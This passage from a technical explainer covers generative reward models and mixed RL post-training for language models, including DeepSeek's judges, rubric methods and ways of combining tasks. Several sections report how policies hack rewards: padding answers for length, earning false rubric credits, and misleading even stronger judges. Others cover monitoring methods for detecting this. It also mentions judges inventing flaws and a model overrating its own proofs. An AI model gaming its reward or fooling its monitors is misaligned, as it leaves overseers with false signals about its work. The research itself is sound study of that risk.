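| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 69.9 | 59.8 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments | 71.0 | 60.4 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments and meta reward model | 72.8 | 63.2 | 70.3 |
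| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 57.6 | 73.8 |

With one judgment, DeepSeek-GRM beat the preference model by only 1.3 points on average. But on pairs with a verifiable answer, it scored 7 points lower than the preference model and not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When given the right answer as a reference, it reached 91.6%. This supports the usual practice of using a judge without a reference only for prompts that have no answer key.

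Without writing principles, the trained model's average fell from 69.9% to 67.5%. Its principles also helped GPT-4o, which scored 78.1% on the hard conversation comparisons when it used them.

DeepSeek also reports that voting can replace a larger model. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 88.5% on RewardBench with 32 judgments, about the same as the 671-billion-parameter version with one (88.4%). But the comparison favors the smaller version, because the larger one skipped the RL phase and was fine-tuned on far less data.

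A judge trained this way can also learn from bad labels. In another published example, a user complains that an assistant's cryptocurrency prices are wrong. One response admits that it has no access to live prices and explains where to find them. The other supplies a new table of "real-time" prices. DeepSeek-GRM gave the honest response 7 and the other 5, but the table was labeled as better, so the paper counts this as a failure. The critique did wrongly credit the table with accurate prices, which the model couldn't check. But RL on that label would have penalized a verdict that many people would consider right.

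All these results measure how well the models judge responses. Liu and colleagues left training a policy with DeepSeek-GRM to future work, partly because of the compute it requires. A generative judge writes its assessment token by token. If each judgment covers four replies and takes 300 tokens, eight judgments take 2,400 tokens, which may be more than the replies themselves. Running the eight in parallel keeps the delay short but doesn't reduce the compute. Liu and colleagues suggested, among other things, writing the principles for each prompt once and reusing them whenever a judge scores new responses.

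### Per-prompt rubrics in DeepSeek-V3.2

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used a generative reward model to train this production model with RL on general tasks, with a separate rubric for each prompt. Reasoning and agent tasks kept rule-based outcome rewards, along with a length penalty and a reward for staying in one language.

A stored rubric keeps the criteria fixed, as do the rewards that Weng and colleagues prepare before training. DeepSeek-GRM generates its principles after processing the responses, so they could favor a response it already tends to score higher, and they may differ the next time.

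Because DeepSeek-V3.2 subtracts only the mean from rewards, the range of the judge's scores affects how much general tasks count in training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* does not report that range.

### DeepSeek-V4: the policy becomes the judge

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek no longer trains preference models that output a single number. Programs still score tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, DeepSeek prepared RL data with rubrics and had a generative reward model evaluate the policy's rollouts. That reward model is the policy itself, and RL trains it for both jobs. (This happens in the training of separate specialists, which DeepSeek later distills into one model.)

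Roughly, the network would write several replies to the caregiving prompt, then judge them against the rubric, writing assessments and scores. One update would use the scores to make the better replies more likely. Another would make good judgments more likely, presumably using cases where people have already supplied the right verdict. *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't give the reward for the second update, so it is unclear whether that reward resembles the +1 and −1 of DeepSeek-GRM.

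DeepSeek gives two reasons for this design. The judge can use all of the policy's reasoning ability, which DeepSeek says makes its scoring highly robust. The model can also generalize from a small, diverse set of human annotations, so DeepSeek needs far fewer of them than it would to train a preference model.

Both claims are plausible, but the passage that makes them gives no supporting numbers, such as how often the judge agreed with people, how many annotations DeepSeek used, or how well a policy trained with a conventional preference model performed. DeepSeek does measure the finished model, including its knowledge, reasoning, coding, Chinese writing and work as an agent. But V4 also has a new architecture, new pretraining data and a new way of combining specialists, so its scores can't show how much the judge contributed.

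Using one network for both jobs saves DeepSeek from maintaining a separate judge, but judging still takes a lot of compute. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token it generates, compared with 27 billion for DeepSeek-GRM.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time, so a reward based only on the verdict reinforces many bad critiques. By contrast, a policy rarely reaches the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck.

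*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, measured how well judges' reasons match those of human experts. The study took comparisons in which experts had explained their preferences and used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate reasons. Each judge then listed its five most important reasons, and another model matched them with the human reasons, using each reason at most once. *Rationale consistency* is the average share of the human reasons that the judge found.

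In one example, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for an app called Tips. The experts preferred Response B because Response A left out the app's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, but they noted that B omitted the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 identified three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini also chose B but identified none of them. It praised B's emoji and its heading, which said that the advertisements were under 100 characters, but it didn't count the characters. A policy could exploit such a judge by adding the same heading to advertisements of any length.

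Across the whole test, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", meaning only that the judge reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The term usually refers to a model hiding its goals.

Even the best of the 19 models matched only about 40% of the human reasons. A judge can score low without reasoning badly, because it can give only five reasons and some of them may be good ones that the expert didn't mention. The measure therefore works better for comparing judges than as an absolute grade.

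More worryingly, when Wang and colleagues trained a judge with RL on verdicts alone, its rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The judge seems to have learned to pick a winner first and then write praise for it.

Their remedy is a gate like those that developers use for policies:

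reward = verdict · rationale

The verdict is 1 if the judge chose the right response and 0 if not. The rationale score is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the judge finds more of the human expert's reasons and lists them earlier, which rewards putting the decisive points first. Suppose the expert gave four reasons and the judge found two of them. If they are first and third in its list, the precision at those positions is 1 and 2/3, and the rationale score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If they are fourth and fifth, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16.

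This reward raised rationale consistency to 37.2%, though on creative writing it reached only 25.3%, barely above where it started. Accuracy also rose, with a 30-billion-parameter judge scoring 82.0% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, compared with 75.7% under the verdict-only reward. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the judge's verdicts stopped matching its reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also trained a policy with each judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, the policy trained with the new judge scored 69.1%, and the one trained with the verdict-only judge scored 62.0%. On hard general prompts, they scored 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margin of error. So a judge that gives better reasons can produce a better policy, most clearly on writing.

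DeepSeek had found a similar fault in a judge of mathematical proofs (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). They trained the judge to list a proof's flaws and then score the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and an expert's, so the judge could earn full reward on a flawed proof by inventing a flaw and giving the right score. They then trained a second judge to check whether the flaws were real, and multiplied the reward by its score. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses, as rated by the second judge, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores remained as accurate as before.

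### EnGRICH: getting more from human critiques

Supervising a judge's reasons requires human explanations, which cost more to collect than simple preferences. In *EnGRICH*, a paper from Tsinghua University and Tencent, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to get more use out of a limited number of explanations. Only 12,000 of their 60,000 comparisons came with a human critique.

They used those critiques to train a helper called MetaCritic, which has two parts. One writes a rubric of key points that a good critique of the two responses should cover. The other checks the judge's critique and labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m matched points, u missing and e incorrect, the critique's score is

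q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

An incorrect point lowers a critique's score more than a missing one. A critique that matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. The judge's reward is −1 for an invalid format, 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 + λq for a right one, where q is the critique's score and λ is its weight. When all the judgments in a group are right, the one with the best critique can still receive the highest reward.

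When all the judgments in a group are wrong, MetaCritic also has the judge revise one of them after seeing the rubric and the labels, but not the right answer. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the original, so the group includes a correct judgment to train on.

The table shows results for judges trained from Gemma 3 12B and for a 4-billion-parameter policy after 100 steps of RL with each judge. RM-NLHF, an earlier method, learns to predict how closely a critique resembles a human one.

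| How the judge was trained | Judge: average of seven tests | Policy: exact instructions (IFEval) | Policy: general chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Policy: creative writing (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training of judge or policy | 63.1 | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Verdicts only | 67.4 | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Rationale consistency | 66.6 | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 67.2 | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
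| EnGRICH | 70.3 | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

EnGRICH's judge was the best on average, and only the policy trained with it improved at following exact instructions. Wang and colleagues' rationale-consistency method had a poor result here, but it could use only the 12,000 comparisons with critiques, while the verdict-only judge learned from all 60,000.

The gain came from extending the human criteria to comparisons without critiques. When Li and colleagues used MetaCritic only on the 12,000 comparisons with critiques, the judge averaged 67.4, no better than with verdicts alone. When they stopped training the rubric writer after its initial fine-tuning, the average fell to 66.7. A rubric writer trained on a few thousand human critiques can therefore make the judge worse unless further training adapts it to new kinds of prompt.

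Qwen3.7-Max turned the human critiques into rubrics, and GPT-5.5 assessed the quality of the judge's critiques, so a mistake that those models share with the judge could go unnoticed. The trained judge runs without MetaCritic, so MetaCritic adds overhead only during training.

### When the judge shares the policy's blind spots

V4's design also risks reinforcing the policy's factual errors, because the judge has the same weights. Suppose the policy has wrongly learned that every employer must grant unpaid leave to caregivers. Three of its four replies state this as a fact, and the fourth tells the user to check. The judge has probably learned the same error, so it may mark the fourth reply down for being vague. Training would then make the only careful reply less likely. A separate judge might catch the mistake, although models trained on similar text often learn the same errors.

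*DeepSeekMath-V2* offers some direct evidence. Shao and colleagues asked their proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it in the same response. It tended to call the proof correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. They then added a reward for honest self-assessment:

reward = 0.76 · proof score + 0.24 · accuracy of score · quality of analysis

This applies only if the format is valid, and all the scores run from 0 to 1. A model that writes a worthless proof gets 0.24 if it accurately explains why the proof fails, and 0 if it rates the proof as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. After this training, the proofs that the model rated highest on competition problems scored well above its average.

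The same project supports DeepSeek's claim that a small number of annotations can be very useful. In the last two rounds of training, DeepSeek labeled new proofs automatically by running the judge many times and checking each flaw it reported. In quality checks, these labels agreed well with experts' judgments. Human experts also gave the finished system's work on the 2024 Putnam competition 118 points out of 120. These results may not carry over to all of V4's tasks, because V4 has to judge poems as well as proofs, and a second reader can confirm a flaw in a proof far more easily than a cliché in a poem.

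Training a judge alongside its policy has also worked when the tasks had checkable outcomes. In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) rewarded each step an agent took with the sum of the final outcome (1 or −1) and the average of three verdicts on that step from a generative judge. They rewarded the judge for verdicts that agreed with this total. The total has the same sign as the outcome unless all three verdicts contradict the outcome, in which case the total is zero. In a text-based household game, updating the judge along with the policy raised success from 51.1% to 55.6%, and the judge's accuracy on individual steps from 47.0% to 52.4%. In computer use, where the policy and judge started from the same model, success rose only from 48.3% to 49.6%.

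A poem has no such outcome to correct the judge, but DeepSeek-GRM gives some reason to hope that training on checkable tasks still improves the judging of such work, as Moonshot assumed for Kimi K2's critic. When DeepSeek removed the mathematics comparisons from the judge's training data, the judge's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 70.4% on hard conversation comparisons, although it rose from 94.1% to 96.1% on easier ones. But these tests have known answers, and many of the hard ones depend on whether a response follows its instructions. They don't show whether a model can recognize faults of taste in its own writing. V4 depends on its small set of human annotations to cover the faults that the policy can't recognize.

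## How the rewards conflict and how models exploit them

A general RL stage can go wrong even when each reward does roughly what its designers intended, because all the rewards act on the same weights and several may act on the same response. Within one response, a reward for style can favor wording that makes the answer less accurate. Across tasks, training the model to give better advice can change weights that it also uses for mathematics. As training continues, the policy also learns to exploit the rewards that are easiest to fool, usually the learned ones.

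These conflicts need different remedies. For example, a better way of combining two scores can stop a polished wrong answer from outscoring a correct one, but it can't stop training on poems from making the model worse at mathematics.

### Style against accuracy in one response

DeepSeek measured a small conflict of this kind when it trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The policy tended to mix languages while reasoning. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, DeepSeek therefore rewarded language consistency, calculated over the reasoning as

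number of words in the target language / number of words

and added this to the rest of the reward on every kind of prompt. To find out what the extra reward cost, it trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without it, the mixing grew steadily worse. With it, consistency held, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find the output easier to read.

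If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer can't score higher than a correct one under this reward, because the language score is never more than 1. But GRPO magnifies small differences when all the answers are correct. If four programs pass their tests and have language scores of 1.00, 1.00, 0.96 and 0.96, training discourages the last two as strongly as if they had failed. This may have caused the coding loss, though DeepSeek doesn't explain it.

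Moonshot acknowledges a more worrying conflict in Kimi K2, whose rubrics may favor answers that sound confident. It gives two reasons. The rubrics reward direct, decisive answers, and they discourage disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". (Neither of the published prescriptive rubrics mentions hedging, so the critic may be applying the ban on self-justification broadly.)

Suppose one reply to the person caring for a parent says that their employer must grant unpaid leave, and another says that this depends on where they work. The second is more accurate but less decisive, and K2's critic has to rank one above the other. Moonshot suggests that later rubrics could treat uncertainty more carefully, but doesn't say how large the bias is or test a remedy. StepFun's penalty for unjustified certainty addresses the same problem, but to apply it fairly, a judge needs an accurate estimate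 of how much certainty the facts support.

DeepSeek-R1's training avoided a conflict between helpfulness and safety by never scoring the same response for both. Each general prompt belonged either to a helpfulness set or to a safety set, and each set had its own reward model. But a refusal could earn full reward on a safety prompt even if a careful, useful answer was possible.

### When training on one task costs another

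The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives unusually detailed scores for Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model, before and after its general RL stage. It also includes scores from the preceding stage, thinking mode fusion, which used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to answer either with written reasoning (thinking mode) or without it. The table shows some of these scores.

| Test | Thinking: after reasoning RL | Thinking: after fusion | Thinking: after general RL | Non-thinking: after fusion | Non-thinking: after general RL |
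|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolUse (in-house) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 86.5 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 92.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 50.4 | 54.6 |
| AIME'24 (mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |

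In thinking mode, general RL brought large gains in tool use, instruction following and conversation, but scores fell by half a point on AIME'24 and by 1.5 points on LiveCodeBench. Alibaba conjectures that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialized ability to solve hard problems. It accepted the loss to make the model more versatile.

The evidence for a conflict between rewards is weaker than it first appears, because 1.9 of the 2.4 points lost on AIME'24 were lost during fusion, which used no rewards. Mathematics and coding scores in non-thinking mode rose during general RL, so the model can't simply have lost its knowledge of these subjects. The loss seems specific to long reasoning.

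The table also can't show which reward was responsible, because Alibaba reports no run with one of the stage's three kinds of reward removed. The preference model may have caused the decline. But the language model may also have become worse at hard problems because it trained on them less, in which case any reward on other tasks would have had the same effect.

DeepSeek-R1 is a counterexample, at least on the surface. Its final RL stage also mixed reasoning with general tasks, and nearly everything improved.

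| Test | Before the final stage | After it |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (conversation) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1746 | 2029 |
| C-SimpleQA (facts, in Chinese) | 66.9 | 63.7 |

However, DeepSeek introduced the general prompts only near the end of that stage. The reasoning scores could have risen during the earlier steps and then fallen slightly, and comparing only the two endpoints would not show the drop.

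### Unequal gradients

Tasks can interfere because each update adds up gradients from every prompt in the batch. A task's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise its reward fastest, and its length shows how strongly the task pulls. If mathematics has gradient g_m, writing has gradient g_w, and the update is a small step of size η along their sum, the mathematics reward changes by about

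η · ( |g_m|² + |g_m| · |g_w| · cos φ )

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. This is negative when cos φ is below −|g_m| / |g_w|. If the gradients are equally long, writing can at worst cancel the progress in mathematics, and only by pointing in exactly the opposite direction. If the writing gradient is much longer, a mild disagreement is enough to make mathematics worse.

*Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) reports that in mixed training, squared gradients are up to 33 times larger for arithmetic than for other tasks, which makes the gradient itself about 5.7 times longer. At that ratio, another task would start to get worse once the angle between its gradient and the arithmetic gradient passed about 100 degrees.

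The paper finds that the tasks with the largest gradients often learn no more than the others, or even less, so greater learning often doesn't justify the imbalance. Arithmetic kept its large gradients after it had made most of its gains, so a task with little left to learn can still dominate the updates.

GRPO puts rewards on one scale, so a poem and a mathematics problem get advantages of similar size. Their gradients can still differ in size, because a gradient also depends on how sensitive the tokens' probabilities are to the weights, and that sensitivity varies between tasks.

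When training MiniMax-M1, MiniMax used a schedule to try to prevent interference between tasks. It began with reasoning tasks scored by rules, then gradually added general tasks, adjusting the balance as training went on. MiniMax says this kept the model from forgetting specialized skills, but its account of the schedule includes no comparison with a run that mixed all the tasks from the start. Training a separate specialist model for each domain avoids shared updates until the developer combines the specialists.

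### DeepSeek-R1: 400 steps out of 1,700

Reward hacking also takes time to develop, so a developer can limit it by training on a weak reward for fewer steps. The final RL stage of DeepSeek's R1 ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because it had found that longer training on those rewards could lead to hacking.

DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on pairs of responses compared by DeepSeek-V3 rather than by people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. It also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favor long answers. During RL, the reward model scored only the final answer, not the reasoning.

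The policy still exploited the reward model. In DeepSeek's published example, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. The reward model had been trained only on non-reasoning questions, so its errors in judging open-ended answers were damaging a skill it was never meant to assess. A developer who monitored only the reward, or only the quality of conversation, could have missed the decline.

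The remedy seems to have worked, since the finished model gained 25 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and its programming scores rose. But we can't tell from these scores whether 400 steps was the best choice, because DeepSeek doesn't report comparable scores for 200 or 800 steps.

The limit also restricts what the model can learn in this stage. DeepSeek says RL remains hard to scale for tasks such as writing, for which DeepSeek has no reliable reward. For these tasks, it used human-annotated supervised data and then ran RL for only hundreds of steps.

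### MiniMax-M1 and longer answers

MiniMax found that its generative reward models preferred longer outputs to shorter, possibly better ones, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. A policy can easily exploit this bias by writing more.

MiniMax first tried to fix the reward model before RL began. It trained the model on responses that varied more in length, source and quality, added examples designed to expose weaknesses, and refined the model's architecture. These measures often failed. A reward model could do well on a fixed set of test responses and still reward length during RL, when the policy kept producing new kinds of response.

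MiniMax then monitored the policy throughout training. If responses grew longer and earned more reward without solving more tasks or showing deeper reasoning, MiniMax stopped to recalibrate the reward model. It also clipped and normalized rewards to reduce the influence of extreme scores.

This approach is sensible because it corrects the bias when the policy starts to exploit it. But MiniMax doesn't report how often it had to recalibrate or how much shorter the responses became. The method also needs an independent measure of success. On a science question with a known answer, MiniMax can see that longer responses aren't more often correct, but for advice or a poem, only another judge could assess whether the extra length improved the response.

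### Hard-to-verify prompts speed up hacking

A learned reward stops being useful sooner on some prompts than on others. Tao and colleagues did four runs on different sets of problems, and the collapse they saw with AceMath-7B-RM as the only reward came in the run on hard-to-verify problems. The table compares the four runs.

| Training problems | Average learned score | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
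| DAPO's set, easy to verify | Rose moderately | Stayed at about 75% to 78% |
| OpenMathReasoning, easy to verify | Rose gradually | Reached about 80% by step 120, then held |
| OpenMathReasoning, half of each kind | Rose past 35 | About 80% at step 100, almost zero by step 150 |
| OpenMathReasoning, hard to verify | Rose past 40 | About 75% at step 50, almost zero by step 150 |

The half-and-half run is the closest to a general RL stage. Including easily checked problems delayed its collapse but didn't prevent it. At step 100, the run looked at least as healthy as the one on easy problems alone, but by step 150 it had collapsed, even though its reward was still rising.

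AceMath-7B-RM was trained on checkable problems, which probably made its scores less reliable on hard-to-verify ones. Difficulty may also have contributed, since some of the hard-to-verify problems may have been hard to solve. On a hard problem, most or all of the rollouts are wrong, so the reward model mostly ranks wrong answers. The paper's main Qwen3 runs also used no KL penalty, so if these runs shared that setting, nothing kept the policy near its starting point.

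HERO remedied this by keeping the learned score within limits set by a verifier. With the half-and-half problems, it scored 10 points higher than the learned score alone on hard-to-verify tests. Limits of 0.05 on either side worked best for easily checked problems. For mixed problems, 0.1 or 0.2 worked better, because the verifier rejected more answers and the learned score was more useful. Still wider limits lowered performance slightly.

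### How policies exploit a rubric judge

A written rubric seems harder to exploit than a single score because a response has to meet specific criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same responses, so any difference in scores came from the judges and not from the rubric.

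Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three models rejected / weight of all new credits

A rate of 0.4 means that 40% of the policy's apparent new progress was false according to all three models.

| | Medical, weak judge | Medical, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
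|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives before RL, share of all verdicts | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during RL | 39% rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 63% rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality, judged without a rubric (scale of 1 to 7) | −2.26 | −0.95 | −1.65 | −0.31 |

A judge that wrongly credits 10% of criteria might seem good enough to train with. But RL selects for responses that earn credit, so the judge's mistakes made up a far larger share of the policy's new gains. (Part of the rise may be an effect of the measure. A criterion that the judge marks as met, then unmet, then met again counts as a new credit each time, and such flickering makes up more of the total once real progress slows.)

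The damage also appeared on an outside test, HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. In further medical runs with the weak judge, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in exploitation as the 7-billion-parameter model.

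The team sorted 53,447 false credits by cause, using GPT-5.4 to describe what had gone wrong in each. A criterion from the caregiving example can illustrate the causes. It requires a reply to explain that unpaid leave protects the person's job but may affect their income.

- **Partial satisfaction (36.0%):** The reply mentions the job but not the income, and the judge accepts half of the criterion as the whole.
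- **Unstated content (34.6%):** The reply recommends unpaid leave, and the judge assumes that the reader will understand the consequences.
- **Loose matching (29.4%):** The reply discusses time off in general, and the judge accepts it because the topic is right.

The strong judge gave about one seventh as many false credits, but the mix of error types was nearly the same and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have learned to produce more of the kinds of responses that judges already wrongly credited, instead of finding new ways to exploit them. If so, a developer could find many of the weaknesses before training by testing the judge on partial and vague answers.

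### When the rubric is the problem

A better judge can't correct a rubric that leaves out something important. For the medical run with the strong judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%.

Training made the policy's answers more complete (+1.07 points on the seven-point scale) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91). The language-model judges preferred the shorter originals, even though such judges often favor long answers, as MiniMax found.

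The likely cause is the rubrics' weighting. About 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that check whether a response contains something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check whether claims are true or unwanted material is absent. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. If those shares carry over to the weighted reward, the gain added about 13 points and the loss subtracted less than 0.2. The policy had almost no incentive to avoid adding false or irrelevant material.

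A rubric's author can list five things that a good reply about caregiving should mention but can't anticipate every way it could mislead someone, so the rubric tends to focus on what the reply should include. The HealthBench rubrics had a similar imbalance, with 76.1% of their weight on content that should be present.

Mahmoud and colleagues say this evidence is correlational. They didn't retrain with rebalanced weights, and they ran each configuration only once. An incomplete rubric is much better than a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which negating the rubrics' criteria cut a score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics lowered performance only gradually.

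One way to reduce the judge's mistakes is to give it less information. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a paper from Huawei, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images. If a criterion says that the response should read a clock correctly, for example, a language model extracts the time from the response and a program compares it with the right answer. The language model sees neither the right answer nor the image, so it can't copy or work out a time that the response failed to give. This is meant to stop judges from giving credit for content that the response doesn't state. A judge still scores the criteria that a program can't check, and a gate stops minor criteria from making up for failure on essential ones.

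In the team's audits, checking with programs and hiding information both reduced false positives on failed responses. With three different sets of training data, the whole method averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 over 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for training on ordinary verifiable rewards. These gains are modest, and each score comes from the best of ten checkpoints, chosen on those same benchmarks. The method also works only when the rubric contains the right criteria.

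### Noticing exploitation during a run

The reward rises whether the policy is improving or cheating, so it can't distinguish the two on its own. A simple check is to have a second judge grade the same responses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce rubric hacking, does this every 20 steps with a stronger judge from another model family. A widening gap between the two scores suggests that the policy is learning the training judge's preferences, while a constant gap may only mean that one judge is more lenient.

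A second frontier judge is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that needs only the policy and the rubrics. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, have it write responses o to a prompt x, and calculate

gap = average of [ log π(o | x) − log π(o | x, rubric) ]

per token. If the policy gives the tokens an average log-probability of −0.8 with the rubric in view and −1.1 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means that the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

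In all four main runs, this measure followed the three frontier models' scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of them. With the weak judges, it stopped improving partway through while the training reward kept rising to the end, so it gave a usable signal to stop. But it can't detect a bad rubric. With the strong judges, it kept improving to the last checkpoint, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

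How long a developer needs to monitor training for reward hacking depends on the flaw in the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a test bed that plants known biases in a judge and records when the policy starts to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi summarize similar experiments in which policies exploited six of eight planted biases. Exploitation began after 68 to 478 steps, so a 50-step trial would have missed it in every case. Policies took longer to exploit biases that were less related to the task.

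A second judge can be fooled as well. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained against judges that reason before scoring. These policies learned to write responses that misled the stronger judge too, and one reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, higher than Kimi K2's 85.0%. A high score from a language-model judge therefore can't rule out reward hacking, though this doesn't mean that K2 was hacking its reward.

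Examining the training outputs directly is a promising alternative. In the experiments with planted biases, an auditing agent given no information about the judge flagged all six runs in which hacking had occurred. Before relying on such an agent, a developer would need to know how often it flags runs without hacking.

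## One mixed run, successive stages, or separate specialists

How badly two rewards interfere depends partly on when each is applied. DeepSeek limited reward hacking in R1 by using preference rewards only in the last 400 steps, and MiniMax phased in its general tasks gradually. Developers also choose whether to put every reward into one mixed RL run, apply the rewards in successive stages, or train a separate copy of the model on each domain and combine the copies afterwards. DeepSeek used a mixed run for DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025 but dropped that approach in its next major model, DeepSeek-V4.

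### DeepSeek-V3.2: everything in one run

The main argument for a single run is that it limits *catastrophic forgetting*. When a model trains only on a new task, its older skills can decay because nothing in the updates protects them. If every batch contains mathematics, agent tasks and conversation, a decline in mathematics causes more rollouts to fail, and later updates can correct it.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a single GRPO stage that merged reasoning, agent and alignment training and ran for thousands of steps. DeepSeek says this balanced performance across domains and avoided the forgetting common in multi-stage training. It gives no figures from a staged run alongside that claim, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

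Before the mixed run, DeepSeek had also trained specialists with large-scale RL in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search, as well as for writing and question answering. It used them to generate training data for the final model. Models trained on that data scored slightly below the specialists, and the RL that followed closed the gap. DeepSeek therefore had specialists before V4, and in V4 it changed how it combined them.

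A single run forces compromises on training settings as well as rewards. DeepSeek found that the best strength for the KL penalty differs between domains, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

### GLM-5: three stages and a repair

Zhipu trained GLM-5, released in February 2026, first with supervised fine-tuning, then with RL on reasoning, RL on agent tasks and finally general RL. Separate stages let a developer fit the training method to the task. In the reasoning stage, Zhipu sampled 32 rollouts per prompt and used each batch for one update, while the model that generated it was still current. Agent rollouts can take far longer, so in the agent stage Zhipu ran rollout generation and training separately to keep fast rollouts from waiting for slow ones.

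The order also puts style last, after the model has learned to reason and use tools. In the general stage, Zhipu gave the model expert human responses as examples of style and quality, because training only on model-written responses tends to produce verbose, formulaic text.

The drawback is the one that DeepSeek wanted to avoid. *GLM-5* acknowledges that optimizing for one objective after another can gradually wear away earlier abilities. Zhipu's remedy is a last stage called on-policy cross-stage distillation, in which the final checkpoints of earlier stages act as teachers. Zhipu takes prompts from each teacher's own training set and mixes them. The current model, now the student, writes a response, and the teacher for that prompt calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The advantage of token y_t is then

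A_t = log π_teacher(y_t) − log π_student(y_t)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is +0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the advantage is −1.39. This calculation uses no verifier or judge. One rollout per prompt is enough because the advantage comes from comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities for each token, not from comparing rollouts.

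Zhipu wants to recover skills learned in fine-tuning, reasoning RL and general RL. General RL comes immediately before distillation, so the teacher from that stage is probably the same model as the student at the start. The advantages computed from this teacher would then begin at zero and grow only if training on the other teachers moved the student away from it. This teacher would preserve the student's new conversational skills while the teachers from earlier stages restored its mathematical skills.

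This is a sensible design, but Zhipu's description of it includes no scores from before and after the repair. GLM-5 also mixes domains within a stage. Its reasoning stage combines mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools in roughly equal shares, and Zhipu reports steady gains in all four. All four use pass-or-fail rewards, however, so these gains provide little evidence about mixing verifiers with preference models.

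### DeepSeek-V4: more than ten teachers

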